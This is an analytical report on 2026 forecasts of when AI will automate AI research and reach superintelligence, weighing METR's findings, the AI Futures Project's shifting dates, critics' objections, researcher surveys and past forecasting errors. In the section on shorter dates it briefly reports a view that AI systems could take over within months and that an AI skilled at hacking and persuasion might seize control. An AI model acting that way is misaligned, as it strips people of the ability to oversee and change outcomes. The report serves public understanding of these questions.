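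The full model gave a later date when the group also required its runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. For the third method, Anthropic's estimates show a steep rise in the share of the company's research and development work led by Claude, from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company based these estimates on its own models' ratings and published them in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

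The agreement between the methods is only limited evidence that their dates are right, because most of them use data from Anthropic or from METR's report on it. One misleading set of figures could therefore shift several dates in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

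A simpler calculation from the group's August update shows how sensitive such dates are. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define uplift as how many times faster programmers work with AI, and assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

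That gives May 2028. A doubling time of eight months would move the date to June 2029, and an uplift of only 1.2 in August, with the original doubling time, would move it to May 2029. The evidence about present uplift is too poor to rule out any of these dates. Anthropic employees surveyed in April reported an average uplift of 4, while a METR study from February found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

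### How the group's dates have moved

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. When the group published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Because delays can be very long, 2027 can be the most likely year even if AGI will more likely than not arrive after it.

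The group's dates then moved later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. The dates have moved earlier since then. The first two rows below come from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| When they forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
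|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

In August, Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Three months later, he expected a harder milestone to be reached in 2027. The group published its reasons each time, which makes the changes easier to judge, but forecasts that change this much in three months could easily change again.

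### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that faster AI research is not evidence of general ability. METR measured progress towards automating AI research but didn't study whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in law, medicine and everything else. People who expect a long wait often say that this step depends on data from outside AI research, which AI companies can't collect quickly. AI agents still do worse than professionals on most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

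The AI Futures Project treats the last step as another research problem for a superhuman AI researcher to work on. That seems right if the obstacle is a missing learning method. But if the obstacle is a lack of data about slow events, such as whether a new manager improves a company over three years, more researchers can't make those events happen faster. The researchers might find ways for AI to learn from less data, as people do.

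Tadepalli also thinks that Anthropic may have used more chips for experiments. METR ruled out growth in training computation as the main cause of the acceleration, but it did not rule out growth in experimental computation. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental computation relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli considers such growth very likely, because a company should give its researchers more chips as they become more productive.

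This objection is good but can explain only part of the speed-up. If the effects multiply, dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 still leaves about 1.5. AI may also be an indirect cause, if the company bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. The distinction still matters for the future, because a speed-up that depends on chips lasts only as long as the company can keep getting more.

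Tadepalli's last main objection is to employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji to estimate the speedup from the latest model, and the reported figure reached 12 times in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree.

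OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs. It estimates that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computation to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, but overall progress is only 10–12% faster. He thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much.

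OpenAI's question excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave, so it understates the total help from AI. It is more comparable to METR's estimate, which also measures a change since late 2025, although the two companies may use AI differently. In August, the AI Futures Project had partly answered the objection that employees may exaggerate in self-reports. If they exaggerate by about the same amount each time, growth in their answers is still evidence of a real increase. Reported coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months.

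### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computation and organisational investment.

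Tadepalli sees Google DeepMind's recovery as further evidence that better internal AI does not determine which company makes progress. In the six months to November, its public models went from far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic to at least roughly even with them, when the two leaders should have pulled further ahead if internal AI were decisive. He concedes that OpenAI and Anthropic may still have stronger unreleased models.

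The steady index is direct evidence that a company can automate most of its coding without its models improving any faster. It doesn't contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic may use AI differently or have better AI. Google DeepMind's position also became less clear in November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview reported by The News International. The interview is weaker evidence than the measured index, but more recent.

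### Whether new knowledge gets harder to find

The columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026) thinks that people who forecast runaway progress misjudge what intelligence can do by itself. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, he argues that "the more you know, the harder it becomes to learn even more". This resembles Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, but Mukunda applies it to knowledge in general. He quotes the physicist Paul Dirac, who recalled in 1975 that second-rate physicists could do first-rate work in the early days of quantum mechanics, whereas by then even a first-rate physicist found it very difficult to do second-rate work.

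Mukunda's best figures come from Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who found that doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If density has doubled 20 to 25 times since then, each doubling needed only about 12–16% more researchers than the last. If AI research is similar, progress would still accelerate as long as each doubling of AI's ability made research more than about 16% faster. AI research may well get harder faster than chip design has, so the comparison doesn't show that an explosion will happen, only that one can happen even though knowledge gets harder to find.

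Mukunda himself cites a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that assumes diminishing returns and gives roughly 60% odds that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR has found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic so far.

He also argues that speeding up one part of a process shifts the bottleneck elsewhere. Computer scientists call the rule behind this Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a research project ten times faster and can't speed up the rest. The project then takes 28% of its original time (20% + 8%), so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only five times as fast. In AI research, the part that AI can't speed up may be waiting for experiments to run.

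Mukunda also argues that intelligence is most powerful where feedback is quick and clear, as in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting, but that curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, where the physicists' laboratory at Los Alamos received 4% of the budget and the plants that made uranium and plutonium received 80%.

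The time that clinical trials take is a strong argument against expecting a superintelligence to cure every disease within a few years of its arrival. It is less relevant to when one will arrive, because human doctors have to wait for the same trials. An AI could outperform all of them and still need ten years to test a drug.

### What surveys of AI researchers have found

In 2023, AI Impacts ran the best-known large survey that asked for dates, with responses from 2,778 researchers who had published work on AI. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median estimate for a 50% chance of its arrival was 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, so the estimate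 moved 13 years closer over a year that included ChatGPT's release.

The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. Other participants estimated when full automation of labour would be possible, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 2116, about 70 years later than the median for the first milestone, although the two sound almost the same. Since asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answers this much, participants probably didn't have a firm date in mind.

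The sample may also be unrepresentative. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the survey went to about 20,000 researchers, so only about one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He thought many questions assumed AI was an existential threat.

AAAI (2025), a report published in March, drew on a panel of 24 experienced researchers and a survey of 475 people. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about half were from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19% worked for companies. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The panel listed weaknesses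 in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for events, causal reasoning and understanding of the physical world.

The 76% figure comes from a question about method, not timing, though people often cite it as evidence that AGI is far off. Someone could think that current approaches will fail and still expect a better one in five years. The answers also predate most of the progress in agents, mathematics and unfamiliar games. The weakness in continual learning has persisted more than the others.

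Newer surveys have mostly asked about researchers' attitudes to AI. University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in summer 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests that worry about fast progress has spread, but a person can want a slowdown without expecting superintelligence soon.

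Experts still disagree when they take more time over their answers. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). When asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts said about 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. OpenAI's models solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

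Researchers who have thought specifically about an intelligence explosion also disagree about when it might happen and whether it is possible at all, according to interviews with 25 of them in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Who expects decades

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, gives one of the longest estimates. In his essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, from about 2020, he wrote that in surveys he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert. Others were then predicting two to seven decades, so his estimate may be centuries.

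Brooks compares AI to aircraft and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aircraft improved enormously over the twentieth century and changed the world, but none could have flown to the Moon. That took rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks thinks that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, is very useful, but that human-level intelligence will require a different approach that nobody has invented yet.

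Brooks argues that nobody can estimate how hard it is to reach human-level intelligence before knowing what technology it will take. He compares this to planning to leave a planet without knowing how strong its gravity is. A planet with twice the Earth's diameter and the same density would have twice the surface gravity, and today's rockets might not get people off it.

The analogy supports uncertainty better than it supports a long wait. If nobody knows how strong the gravity is, it could also be weaker than Brooks expects. He admits that he held the belief before he found the analogy. He also expected AI applications to keep people in the loop "at one level or another, for many decades". People still supervise AI in 2026, but much less closely than in 2020, because agents now work alone for days.

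Outside surveys, few people who reject a date of 2027 argue that superintelligence is decades away. Tadepalli's objections are as consistent with 2030 as with 2050. LeCun thinks language models won't lead to real intelligence, which implies that another approach is needed but not how long it will take to arrive. The neuroscientists' median of 2125 is for emulating a human brain, so it is relevant only to people who think superintelligence requires emulation.

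### Who moved to shorter dates in 2026

Dwarkesh Patel had made one of the best arguments that superintelligence would take longer to arrive, and in 2025 his median date for human-like learning on the job was 2032. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6–12 months. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that other experts say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

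These predictions concern different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until some AI has a given ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until people can no longer change the outcome. An AI system that was good enough at hacking and persuasion might take over without being better than people in virtually all domains, so Christiano's date can't be used as a date for superintelligence.

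Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have changed their minds months before METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

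Tadepalli calls the recent changes to forecasts "suspiciously asymmetric". If evidence of acceleration brings someone's date forward by years, evidence against it, such as Google DeepMind's steady index, should push the date back at least a little.

### Which past forecasts were wrong

Early AI forecasts were often far too optimistic. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. Recent errors have mostly been underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic,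 though only slightly.

Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted a score of only 32% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

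Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group of mostly junior AI professionals, whose median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their accuracy on the benchmarks is some evidence of good judgement, but predicting benchmark results a year ahead is much easier than predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

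A website that grades famous predictions gives a very different impression. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger (2026) had settled five and found that only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses had all come too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
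- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The website's list doesn't represent forecasters in general, because it collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. The two records also conflict less than they seem to, since Todd found that company leaders were a little early, and three of the four misses came from them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wasn't wrong by much, at least about his own company. Mukunda notes that by September 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged. Hinton's miss is more serious. He was right that AI would get good at reading scans, but radiologists also do many other things, and hospitals change slowly.

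Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Stretching those five years in the same proportion gives a date between 2030 and 2040. But Todd's rule is based on only 18 months of forecasts, and a correction that works for benchmarks and revenue may not work for AGI.
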